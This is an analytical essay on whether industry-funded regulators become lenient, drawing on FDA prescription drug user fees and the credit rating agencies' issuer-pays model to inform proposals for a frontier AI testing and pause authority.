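# Industry Funding and the Independence of AI Regulators: Lessons from FDA User Fees and Credit Ratings

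## What is at issue when a regulator is paid by the firms it regulates?

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis called for a new American body to test the most capable AI models before their release. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the companies building them if the danger seemed to warrant one. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of those companies, and he expects industry to provide most of the body's funding.

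Many regulators are funded by the firms they oversee. In 2021 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed regulators of sectors such as energy, water and transport. According to its *Financial resources*, half of the 57 that answered were funded entirely by fees, 28% entirely by the national budget, and the rest by a mixture. Fees save taxpayers money, but they also mean that the people who judge a firm are paid, directly or indirectly, by that firm, and critics have long suspected that this makes them lenient. Much of the evidence on whether it does comes from two American cases: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has collected fees from drug companies since 1992, and the credit rating agencies, private firms that graded mortgage bonds for the banks selling them in the years before the 2008 financial crisis.

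### The terms

A user fee is a charge that a regulated firm pays a regulator for a service, such as reviewing its product. A levy is a compulsory charge on a whole industry, which firms owe under a formula whether or not they request a service. Official American usage does not separate the two, and GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2015), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, calls both "regulatory user fees". One of its examples, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shows why the distinction is useful. The commission charges licence holders for particular regulatory services and also bills them annually. The service charges depend on how much work a licence holder causes, while the annual bill is owed regardless of that work. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* similarly distinguishes charges that follow from a voluntary choice, such as entering a national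 park, from taxes, which are compulsory. A levy is close to a tax by that test, because firms cannot choose whether to owe it.

The Academy for Educational Development (2013) counted seven common ways of funding a regulatory commission. One is the appropriation, money that a legislature grants an agency from general public funds, usually each year. Several others are levies, such as a flat assessment on each company or a recurring charge on sales. The categories can overlap. GAO found that some American agencies collect fees that they cannot spend until Congress appropriates them.

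In an issuer-pays arrangement, the party being evaluated hires and pays the evaluator. The name comes from the bond market, where the company or bank that issues a bond pays an agency to rate it.

Regulatory capture means that a regulator's decisions come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) add that the bad outcome must result from industry influence. A regulator that fails through incompetence is not captured, and neither is one that listens to industry but still serves the public. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to show both the harm and how industry brought it about. Wei and colleagues list fifteen routes to capture, from lobbying to the hiring of former officials. They do not list fees to a public agency separately; the nearest entries are donations to politicians and influence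 over private bodies such as auditors. An agency that takes no money from industry can therefore still be captured by another route.

A pause authority is a body with the power to order frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to stop training or releasing them. Some 2026 proposals would create at least part of such a body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom of California published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations do not yet have the force of law.

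### Independence from whom?

People who praise an "independent" regulator often don't say whom it should be independent of. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) argues that industry, governments, politicians and consumer groups all have strong reasons to pressure a regulator. Where money is concerned, the regulator's relationships with industry and politicians matter most. It is independent of firms, or of ministers and legislators, to the extent that they cannot reward or punish it for its decisions.

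A reform that makes a regulator more independent of politicians can make it less independent of industry, or the reverse, because whoever supplies the regulator's money can threaten to stop. If an agency depends on a yearly appropriation, a legislator with an angry manufacturer in his district can hint at trouble over next year's budget. The OECD calls the budget decision a "pinch-point" for undue influence and thinks annual budgets are more vulnerable than longer ones, yet 90% of the regulators in its survey had their budgets decided every year. If the agency switches to fees, the legislator's hint loses much of its force, but the agency's income then rises and falls with the industry. Fee-funded regulators told the OECD that a downturn in their sector was among the main threats to their funding, which gives them a stake in the sector's prosperity that a tax-funded regulator lacks.

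Abolishing the fees would return control of the regulator's budget to legislators, whom industry also lobbies. The regulator may therefore gain less independence from industry than the reform promises, because firms could still influence its funding through the budget committee.

Plans for overseeing AI differ widely in who could cut off the overseer's income. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies were preparing their own standards body, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had first wanted federal supervision, but gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Politicians could not cut off such a body's income, but the three companies could if they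 pay for it. If an agency of the kind Amodei wants depended on a yearly appropriation, politicians could cut off its income and the companies could not.

Making a regulator less dependent on politicians need not make it equally dependent on firms. The OECD notes that funding for several years at a time can shield a regulator from politically motivated changes, and the longer term does not itself give firms more influence. Some oversight is still desirable, because a regulator that answered to nobody for its money could overcharge firms or waste what it collected. The OECD advises against letting regulators set their own cost-recovery fees without arm's-length oversight.

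### Five features of a funding arrangement

Much public argument stops at the question of who pays. That is only one of five features that can shape a regulator's incentives.

1. Who pays. It may be taxpayers, the firms under examination, or the people who rely on the verdict, such as investors who read a bond rating.
2. Who sets the amount. In the OECD's survey 43% of fee-funded regulators set the level of their fees themselves, and another 45% proposed a level for a parliament or ministry to approve.
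3. Who chooses the examiner. A firm may have to go to one particular body, or it may pick from several.
4. Whether income depends on the verdict. An examiner may earn the same whatever it decides, or it may lose money by saying no.
5. What terms come with the money. These include deadlines, expiry dates and limits on what the agency may spend the money on. A companion study, GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2013), points out that narrow limits on spending strengthen Congress's control and make it harder for the agency to move resources when needs change.

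In Belgium, one of these features changed while the others stayed roughly the same. Until the end of 2021, the country's energy regulator was funded by surcharges on the electricity and gas that consumers used, and it set the rate per unit itself, within yearly totals set by the government. Since January 2022, the finance ministry has collected a special duty on the same electricity and gas and passed the money to the regulator, up to a budget that parliament approves.

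Suppose that two countries each have five drug makers, that every maker submits four products a year, and that each country's regulator needs $100 million a year to operate. In the first country, the law requires every maker to pay $20 million a year, regardless of what it submits. In the second, the regulator charges $5 million for each product it approves and nothing for those it refuses. If both regulators approve all twenty products, their accounts look identical, with each receiving $100 million from five drug makers. If each refuses four, the first still receives $100 million, but the second receives $80 million and must cut a fifth of its spending. This can matter even if nobody takes a bribe, as long as the second regulator's director knows, while reviewing a doubtful product, that refusing it will lose the agency $5 million.

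If the second country charged for every application, approved or not, its regulator would no longer lose a fee by refusing one. But if drug makers could also take their products to a rival examiner, a maker that resented one refusal could move all four of next year's applications elsewhere, along with $20 million in fees. The regulator would then risk four times as much on a single decision as it did when it charged only for approvals. The first country's regulator could also face pressure if its levy statute lapsed every five years and legislators consulted the drug makers about renewing it. It would then have good reason to worry about its reputation with the drug makers as the renewal date approached.

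The FDA and the rating agencies both get some or all of their funding from those they judge, but they are very different test cases because only the rating agencies can lose business to a competitor. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States needs the FDA's approval and can't go to another agency, though it can lobby, complain to Congress or sue. A bank selling a bond could choose among several rating agencies, and an agency that disappointed it might lose both that bond and the next.

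In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call issuer-pays the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. The analogy fits well where a developer chooses among competing evaluators, but less well where every developer must get approval from a single body, which is what Hassabis's proposal would lead to. In the proposal's early, voluntary stage, though, a developer could decline to submit a model, so the examiner would depend on firms' cooperation and have some reason to keep them happy even without rivals.

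### Harmful approvals and needless refusals

A regulator can approve a harmful product, or it can block or delay a safe one. With imperfect evidence, it cannot avoid both mistakes. If it demands more tests, it will catch more harmful products but also delay more safe ones.

Critics expect a regulator funded by industry to approve too many harmful products. A firm whose product is wrongly blocked knows at once, can calculate its loss, and helps fund the regulator, while people harmed by a wrongly approved product may not learn the cause for years and pay the regulator nothing. An agency attentive to its funders will therefore hear much more about needless refusals than about harmful approvals.

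Brokerage regulation offers an example of what worries people about industry funding. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Hassabis takes as his model, is a private body funded by the American stockbrokers it polices and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) reports that FINRA gained the power to put a warning label on high-risk brokerages but labeled none in the first year. Using public records of complaints and disciplinary events, SLCG Economic Consulting found at least thirteen that it thought deserved the label. However, SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities, which may bias its assessment. There is also no taxpayer-funded FINRA to compare with, so the leniency may have causes other than industry funding.

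A regulator that takes no industry money may already be too cautious, because a death caused by an approved drug makes the news, while the death of a patient waiting for a good drug usually goes unnoticed. If so, some pressure from industry could move the agency closer to the right balance. More or faster approvals after a switch to fees would then prove little without evidence of how the additional approvals turned out.

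The other complication is that firms that fund a regulator might want leniency for themselves but many needless refusals for their rivals. In the oldest economic account of capture, which Wei and colleagues trace to the economist George Stigler in 1971, incumbents welcome strict rules because the rules keep newcomers out.

### The case for charging the industry

Defenders of industry funding start from the polluter-pays principle in environmental policy, arguing that a firm that creates a risk should pay to have it checked. If taxpayers pay instead, the product's price understates its full cost, the firm has reason to make too much of it, and people who never use it subsidise those who do. An earlier GAO guide from 2008, also titled *Federal User Fees*, makes the milder claim that well-designed charges on those who benefit from a government service can promote efficiency and fairness as well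 as relieve taxpayers.

The principle does not require industry to pay for everything, because the public also gains from knowing that a medicine or an AI model is safe. ACUS (2023), the federal body that advises American agencies on procedure, repeats a recommendation that fees need not recover the full cost of a service that significantly benefits the general public.

Defenders also argue that industry funding can support a regulator's independence, because a regulator that cannot afford its own experts and equipment has to rely on the firms' tests and their account of the results, even if it is legally independent. Hassabis wants substantial funding for this reason, since the body he proposes would have to hire first-rate technical staff and buy enough computing power for large-scale testing. Wei and colleagues include agencies without the money to make or enforce policy among their examples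 of captured outcomes, which implies that an industry can gain as much by keeping its regulator short of money as by paying it. I would not rely heavily on the OECD's survey here, since most regulators under every type of funding said that they had enough money, and complaints of shortage were most common, at 41%, among those with mixed funding.

The polluter-pays argument is a strong argument for making developers bear the cost of regulation, but not for letting them choose their examiners or making an examiner's income depend on the verdict. It is also compatible with keeping industry money away from particular tasks. Nguyen and colleagues would have AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but would use only money from outside the industry to fund defining what "safe" and "tested" mean.

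## How did drug companies come to fund FDA reviews, and on what terms?

From the 1950s until the mid-1980s, the FDA rejected repeated proposals to charge drug companies for reviewing their products. It always argued that the public should pay because drug review protected the public. *PDUFA Lays the Foundation* is an insider's account of this history by Junod and Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's drug centre. It describes an internal study from 1983 in which officials feared that fees would make the agency "very dependent" on collecting them. They also feared that companies paying heavily for reviews would want more say over them, and that the public might suspect a conflict of interest after a controversial decision.

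A shortage of money changed the FDA's position on fees. From 1985 the Reagan administration wrote fees into the agency's budget every year in place of public money. Each year Congress rejected the fees and restored the money, sometimes so late that the FDA warned its staff of possible layoffs. The agency proposed fees of its own in 1985, which Frank Young, the commissioner at the time, later attributed to "a moment of desperation". Drug companies called the proposal a tax on innovation. They particularly disliked the prospect of their payments going toward the federal deficit instead of drug review.

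Reviews, meanwhile, had become very slow. ASPE's *FDA User Fees* (2023), a brief from the policy office of the US health department, puts the average at 29 months in the late 1980s, although the law allowed only 180 days. According to BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026), more than 70% of new medicines went on sale abroad first. BIO, the biotechnology companies' trade association, has an interest in describing reviews as slow, but AIDS activists also protested outside the FDA's headquarters about slow approvals.

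ASPE blames the delays mainly on a shortage of money. Woodcock and Junod also blame bad management at the drug centre and companies that filed unfinished applications to start the review clock, leaving blank pages for results still to come. One office of 66 people had two computers. Some of the later gain in speed therefore came from making companies file complete applications and appointing project managers to track them, changes that more public money might also have achieved.

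### The bargain of 1992

Gerald Mossinghoff, the president of the drug manufacturers' association, broke the deadlock. He had come from the Patent Office, which was funded entirely by application fees, and he thought that an underfunded FDA was bad for his members. The association offered to support fees on four conditions. The fees had to be reasonable, they had to add to the FDA's public funding, and the agency could spend them only on reviewing drugs and biologics (medicines made from living organisms). The FDA and Congress also had to commit to a long-term reform of the review process. According to Woodcock and Junod, getting a drug approved one month sooner saved a company more than the fee.

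Senator Ted Kennedy had feared that fees would make the FDA beholden to industry, but he came to see slow approvals as harmful and helped pass the bill. President George H. W. Bush signed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) shortly before the 1992 election. In exchange for the fees, the FDA agreed to clear its backlog and to meet review deadlines of 12 months for standard applications and six months for priority applications, which were for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment, diagnosis or prevention of a disease.

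### What a company pays

A company owes the application fee when it submits a drug for review, whatever the FDA later decides. For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the fee is $4,600,753 for an application that requires clinical data and half that for one that doesn't, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. In 1993 it was about $100,000, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians. The fee is still small compared with the cost of developing a drug. ASPE estimates that from 2000 to 2018, fees made up between 0.5% and 2% of the cost of developing a new drug, complex device or vaccine. A small business can apply for a waiver on its first application.

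In 1983, FDA officials considered charging only for the applications they approved, which were then about 70% of the total. Under the rule Congress later adopted, the FDA does not lose the application fee when it refuses an application. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant quoted in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, says the fee "does not buy yes" but does buy timely reviews and more reviewers.

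The second charge is an annual programme fee, now $416,857, on each approved prescription product. A company pays at most five of these fees for products covered by the same application, according to Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026). The programme fee replaced two older annual charges, one on marketed products and one on factories. David Kessler, the commissioner who led the FDA's side in 1992, wanted annual charges because income from applications alone would have risen and fallen with the number of submissions. In his design, the application fee and the two annual charges each raised a third of the total, so two-thirds came from companies that already had drugs on the market.

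The FDA's income from programme fees depends on its past verdicts, because a drug that is never approved never owes the fee. But the amount at stake in any one decision is tiny. A newly approved product brings in $416,857 a year, less than 0.03% of the $1.5 billion that the FDA estimates as its base fee revenue for fiscal 2027. Even that share overstates the effect, because the statute fixes a revenue total, adjusted yearly, and the FDA works out the rates from it. One more product on the market should therefore mostly lower the rate that everybody pays the following year.

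The FDA has more reason to care about the industry's overall output. After the first renewal, in 1997, planners assumed that fee-paying applications would grow by 7% a year. Fee collections fell well short of the forecast, and when the next talks began the FDA had no reserves left to keep the programme running if renewal came late. It now calculates the application fee from a ten-year average of submissions, which should reduce the effect of a year with few applications.

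The programme fee resembles a levy, since a company owes it every year without asking for anything, but in law it is a user fee. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that agencies could charge fees only to identifiable recipients of a special benefit. Woodcock and Junod report that the FDA's negotiators therefore made sure the money bought things useful to industry, because otherwise the fee would have counted as an unauthorised tax. Some of the apparent deference to the companies that pay may come from this legal status. A levy that Congress openly enacted as a tax would not need to be justified by a special benefit to the payers.

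### Deadlines, expiry and the negotiating table

The 1997 renewal cut the deadline for standard reviews from 12 months to 10 and left the deadline for priority reviews at six. The FDA now counts both from a filing date 60 days after submission, so a company waits about 12 months for a standard review and eight for a priority review. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) gives the same figures as the median approval times. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1,355 products over a longer period, shows that the median review time fell from 26.6 months before PDUFA to 9.9 months after a further law in 2012.

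The FDA can meet a deadline by either approving or refusing a drug. Woodcock and Junod write that the agency saw this distinction between deciding on an application and approving it as critical to a credible review. To refuse, the FDA can send the company a "complete response letter", which lists the deficiencies that prevent approval. A deadline may still push a hurried reviewer toward one answer, and researchers have since tested this possibility. The deadlines certainly put the staff under strain, and by the end of the second five-year period reviewers were skipping training to meet them.

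Congress must renew PDUFA every five years, or the FDA loses the power to collect the fees. In earlier cycles, according to BIO, the agency prepared layoff notices for thousands of drug reviewers as the deadline approached. Yet the FDA's negotiators came to like the expiry date because it gave them a regular chance to revise terms that had worked badly.

Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry privately negotiate the deadlines and other goals, then set them out in a commitment letter that goes to Congress. Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*, reports that the latest letter took 127 negotiating sessions. Companies can question the FDA closely in these talks. In February 2026, according to RAPS, their representatives asked why the FDA's payroll spending under the programme had risen in a year when it laid off staff. Anyone paying the fees might fairly ask that, but few patients are in a position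 to do so.

The public gets a parallel series of meetings, which Congress has required since 2003. Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*, reviewed the minutes of 22 of these meetings from three renewals and concluded that they served mainly as listening sessions built around presentations by FDA staff. Participants could offer opinions but had no part in the bargaining. Of 54 people who attended in the latest of the three renewals, 45 had ties to the drug industry. The researchers defined ties broadly, as any financial, leadership or collaborative relationship, so a patient group with one industry partner would count.

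### The trigger, and who pays now

The manufacturers' first condition remains in force through a rule known as the trigger. The FDA may collect fees only if Congress keeps the agency's public funding at or above a set baseline, according to American Action Forum, a think tank. Without such a rule, Congress could cut a dollar of public money for every dollar of fees, and companies would be paying more for the same service. A similar condition blocked a 2007 programme to review drug advertisements aimed at consumers before they ran. The FDA and industry had agreed that fees should support the reviews, but the public money on which the programme depended never arrived, so the FDA could not use fees for it.

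The trigger sets a minimum for public funding but does not make it grow. According to ASPE, the FDA's budget rose from just under $1 billion in 1992, all public money, to almost $6 billion in 2020, about half of it from fees. Woodcock and Junod suspect that legislators thought PDUFA had taken care of drug regulation and so sent scarce money elsewhere. Activities not funded by fees suffered as a result. The agency left posts in other areas vacant to keep its promises on drug review, and it continued to struggle with surveillance of drug factories and imports.

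The FDA's dependence on industry fees varies with the budget measured. Fees paid for 42.5% of the human drugs programme in fiscal 2006, 66% in fiscal 2022 and, according to Ziaks and colleagues, over 70% by fiscal 2025. For drug review alone, BIO puts the share at more than 75%. For the whole agency, ASPE put it at 46% in fiscal 2022 and RAPS at about half in 2025. The whole-agency figure averages very different programmes, since fees cover all of the FDA's tobacco regulation and almost none of its work on food.

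At a 2007 workshop, Young asked a panel of former FDA commissioners whether they would choose PDUFA or an appropriation of the same size. All of them chose the appropriation, including Kessler, who had negotiated the fees.

### What the renewals added

Because the FDA cannot do without the fees, Congress has to pass each renewal, and a bill that has to pass attracts other proposals. *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Holland & Knight, calls the legislation an opportunity to reform the review process and urges clients to settle their priorities early. After the first renewal, a Senate adviser quoted in Pink Sheet's *FDA REFORM DEBATE MAY SPUR "MORE INFORMED" OVERSIGHT OF FDA BY CONGRESS* said the renewal had established a "five-year cycle" for reviewing drug law as a whole.

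Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2022), in *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, read every renewal bill passed by then. They found that the bills had changed the standard of evidence for approval, the faster pathways, companies' role in FDA decisions, what companies may tell doctors about their products, and the entry of generic drugs. They judged that most of the changes favoured industry by lowering standards, shortening approval times or involving companies more in the process.

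Congress renewed PDUFA in 1997 as part of a law that the Congressional Research Service's *Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997* describes as the first comprehensive revision of the drug laws in 30 years, with new standards for review and approval. Under the renewal, a company that asked for a meeting would get one within 30, 60 or 90 days. The law that renewed PDUFA in 2012 created new designations for expedited review that did not require evidence of added therapeutic benefit. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* recounts that the 2022 commitment letter added more types of meeting, over 200 staff and greater use of "real-world evidence", which comes from ordinary medical care rather than trials.

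At first the FDA could spend fees only on work before approval, so they sped drugs to market but did not fund safety monitoring afterward. Several drugs then had public safety failures. Posicor, a treatment for high blood pressure, left the market in 1998 after reports of dangerous interactions with other drugs. It had been sold for less than a year, and nearly a quarter of a million people had taken it. The 2002 renewal let the FDA spend fees on safety monitoring, but only for up to two years after approval, or three for drugs with special risks.

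Congress lifted those limits in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx and other drugs had caused new alarm. The renewal set aside $225 million for safety work after approval, out of about $1.96 billion in fees planned over five years. The same law gave the FDA the power to require new studies and label changes for drugs already on sale, and to keep a drug off the market unless its maker carried out a plan to manage its risks.

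The 2007 law is the best evidence that the renewals did not only benefit industry, because a bill that must pass can also carry stricter rules. Mitchell and colleagues count shorter approval times as a favour to industry, although many patients wanted them too. They also did not compare the renewals with drug laws that passed separately, so they can't show that the fees caused the tilt towards industry. They say only that the FDA's dependence on fees "may advantage" industry. According to Woodcock and Junod, the FDA's negotiators thought that excessive demands came as often from Congress as from companies.

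### The renewal due in 2027

The FDA's current authority to collect these fees expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA published a proposed commitment letter for the next five years on August 14, 2026, held a public meeting on September 16 and set October 16 as the deadline for comments, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). The agency must send the final version to Congress by January 15. BIO, which calls itself a lead industry negotiator, supports the agreement, and so does PhRMA, which represents the large drug companies. The remaining risk is that the White House or Congress will use the bill as a bargaining chip, which BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) described as very likely.

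The review deadlines would stay the same, although the FDA could extend a deadline once at its discretion. Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) reports that base revenue would fall by $48.3 million, that companies would get half off the fee for applications with data from a new early-stage trial anchored in the United States, and that only American companies would still qualify for the small-business waiver. The last two terms would use the fee to influence where companies do their research, which is unrelated to the cost of a review.

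The letter also commits the FDA to hire an outside assessor, who would study first-round reviews and recommend ways to reduce missed deadlines, extensions and complete response letters, which refuse approval of an application in its current form. The Chamber of Commerce welcomes this, complaining that the FDA sends too many of these letters about drugs it later approves, often because of problems at a factory. Patients also benefit if an earlier meeting can resolve the factory problem. But under this agreement with the companies that pay it fees, the FDA will also treat fewer refusals as a sign of success.

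### PDUFA on the five features

| Feature | Under PDUFA | Opening for industry influence |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Drug companies, for about three-quarters of drug review; taxpayers for the rest | Large |
| Who sets the amount | Congress, after talks between the FDA and industry | Moderate |
| Who chooses the examiner | Nobody; every company must go to the FDA | None |
| Whether income depends on the verdict | Application fee: no. Programme fee: yes, by a very small amount per drug | Very small |
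| What terms come with the money | Review deadlines, five-year expiry, negotiated goals, limits on spending, the trigger | Large |

These ratings are judgements, and the second is the most debatable. Companies help negotiate the total, but they can't withhold it once Congress has passed the law. A company whose drug is refused still owes its fees the next year, so no single company can punish the FDA through its budget. The industry acting together has more leverage, mainly in the year or two before a renewal. If the fees have made the FDA more lenient, the effect is most likely to appear in the pace of reviews and the general rules for approval, where companies share an interest, rather than in special treatment for one company's drug.

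## Did industry fees change the FDA's decisions?

Industry fees almost certainly made the FDA faster, because they paid for more reviewers. It is much less clear whether they also made it more lenient. Researchers have compared drugs approved before and after 1992, years when the FDA had many staff and years when it had few, and drugs approved just before a deadline and at other times. But nobody has been able to compare the FDA with one that got the same money from taxpayers and worked under the same deadlines.

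### Speed

*Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2004) covers 662 approved drugs and biologics, nearly all submitted between 1979 and 2002. The average time from submission to approval was already falling before companies paid any fees, from 33.6 months in the years up to 1986 to 28.2 months from 1987 to 1992. It then fell to 18.6 months under the first user fee act and 16.1 months under the second.

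To separate the law's effect from the earlier decline, the researchers estimated the underlying trend and measured how much faster approval times fell after September 1992, controlling for the type of drug and its priority status. The underlying decline was 1.7% a year. PDUFA added 7.6% a year until 1997 and 3.6% a year from then until 2002. They estimated that without the law, the average approval time would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 months in 2002. It fell to 14.2 months, so by this estimate PDUFA accounted for about 62% of the decline.

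This estimate depends on a guess about what would have happened without the law. When the researchers added measures of whether the FDA had a confirmed commissioner, one version of the model showed an underlying increase instead of a decline, and a much larger effect from PDUFA. They considered those results fragile. One of the researchers, the economist Tomas Philipson, was working at the FDA as an adviser at the time, although few people dispute that PDUFA sped up approvals.

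Berndt and colleagues did not include the number of reviewers in their model, so their estimate for PDUFA includes any effect of the extra staff. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied staffing directly and found that, across 843 applications submitted from 1977 to 2000, review times were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff. The amount of money for staff mattered much more than its source. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) that the effect of staffing was visible several years before PDUFA. His team found no clear effect of the law beyond that of the staff it paid for.

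The 3.3-month figure can't hold over the whole period. The FDA's drug centre gained about 1,350 employees between 1981 and 2005, which at that rate would have shortened reviews by almost 45 months, longer than the average review took at the start. The first few hundred reviewers probably made more difference than the last few hundred.

The two studies are compatible. PDUFA sped up reviews, largely by paying for more staff. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002) also credited the fees with providing the money to hire more reviewers. Congress could have paid for those staff instead, but it might never have done so.

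Critics suspected that the FDA would give the largest companies special treatment. Mark Fendrick, the senior author of the 2003 study, told HealthDay (2003) that he had seen "no evidence of preferential treatment". Larger companies did get faster approvals, however. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) examined 766 new drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000 and attributed the advantage mainly to two causes. Reviewers knew the large companies from earlier applications, and the FDA favoured early entrants among treatments for a disease. Neither cause requires fees, and more than half of the study period came before the FDA began charging them.

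Under the first PDUFA, the FDA usually met its deadlines by telling companies what was wrong with their applications, rather than by approving the drugs. It had promised to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months, and it generally did. But of the standard drugs in Berndt and colleagues' data that eventually won approval, only 14% won it within 12 months. For priority drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the share was 22%. This is hard to reconcile with the crudest version of capture, in which reviewers approve drugs because the applicants pay.

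### Withdrawals and warnings

If the FDA became less careful as it became faster, a larger share of the drugs it approved should have turned out to be dangerous. In its 2002 report, GAO found that about 3.1% of the drugs approved in the years before PDUFA later left the market for safety reasons, compared with about 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000.

That small overall increase includes a sharp rise, from 1.6% for drugs approved in 1993–1996 to 5.3% for those approved in 1997–2000. However, these rates represent only two drugs and seven drugs, respectively. The FDA replied that there had been no "real" increase, according to Pink Sheet's *Rx Approval Times Depend On Amount, Not Source, Of FDA Funds* (2003). In *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*, the consumer group Public Citizen said the same report confirmed that the fees had created "a massive conflict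 of interest".

Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, compared drug withdrawals before PDUFA with those under its first two versions and found no statistically significant difference. This result is only weakly reassuring, because there were so few withdrawals that the test could easily have missed a doubling of the rate.

Boxed warnings are more common than withdrawals, so they give researchers more data. A boxed warning, printed inside a black border on the drug's label, is the FDA's strongest warning. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval* (Frank et al., 2014) followed 748 new drugs approved between 1975 and 2009. In up to 16 years on the market, 26.7% of drugs approved after PDUFA received a new boxed warning or were withdrawn, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. Coauthor Sidney Wolfe had founded Public Citizen's health research group and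 was a prominent critic of the fees.

Warning counts are hard to interpret because they depend on the FDA's powers as well as on the drugs. The FDA could not order a company to change a label until the 2007 law, and the medical news outlet AJMC reports that this new power may explain why some safety actions now come sooner. Two equally dangerous drugs, one from 1985 and one from 2000, could therefore end up with different labels. Even Public Citizen's newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills, which cited the study by Frank and colleagues, concluded that the causes included not only industry money but also the changes in law, regulation and attitudes that came with it.

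The economist Mary Olson estimated in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* that the fee programme increased the speed of review by 50%. Her later paper, *The Risk We Bear* (2008), tested whether faster review itself caused harm. It found more reports of serious adverse reactions for drugs that the FDA had reviewed faster. But reporting is voluntary and nobody verifies the reports, according to the news site Flatland. The FDA also reviews drugs faster when patients need them urgently, and very sick patients are more likely to be hospitalised or die whatever they take. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem but probably can't remove it.

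### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a different comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Among drugs approved after PDUFA, they compared those the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with all the others. Industry was paying in both cases, so any difference between the groups would point to the deadline. They found severe safety problems, meaning a boxed warning or a withdrawal, in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the rest.

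The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Carpenter admitted his team had missed "four or five" boxed warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. The near-deadline rate was now three times the other rate, down from almost five times. The finding rested on few drugs, about 13 in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other.

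Another of the FDA's objections is harder to interpret. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, said the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's data, only 28% of drugs were approved then. The most likely explanation is that the two sides counted from different dates. When a company resubmits an application that the FDA has sent back, a new deadline applies. Throckmorton's statement fits the data on approval times only if it includes those later deadlines, whereas Carpenter's team seems to have counted from the first submission. Some drugs in Carpenter's comparison group may therefore also have been approved close to a deadline. If later deadlines are as harmful as first ones, his method would understate the difference between the two groups.

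Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) extended the work in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first examining the timing of approval for 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting for a decision. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, approval was about eight times as likely in month six as in month four, and by month eight the chance had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Drugs submitted before PDUFA showed no such peak.

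Standard drugs are a better test because their deadline changed. Under the original 12-month deadline, approvals bunched in month 12. After the 1997 renewal shortened the deadline to ten months, they bunched in month ten, although the drop in approvals over the following months was too small to be statistically reliable. Drug companies paid fees before and after the change, so the source of the money can't explain why the peak moved.

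The team then looked at the safety of 337 drugs. Drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines had 6.9 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning, compared with other drugs. They also had more safety alerts. The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, and its published standard error is consistent with anything from about 1.5 to 32 times the odds.

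Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from rushing the last stage of a review, when staff consult outside advisers and settle the wording of the label. In 2003, FDA employees told the health department's inspector general that they had to "rush to finalize drug labels". Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee of outside experts than drugs reviewed before the deadlines existed. There was weaker evidence that drugs approved near their deadlines were especially likely to miss this step, with a statistically significant result in only one of two models.

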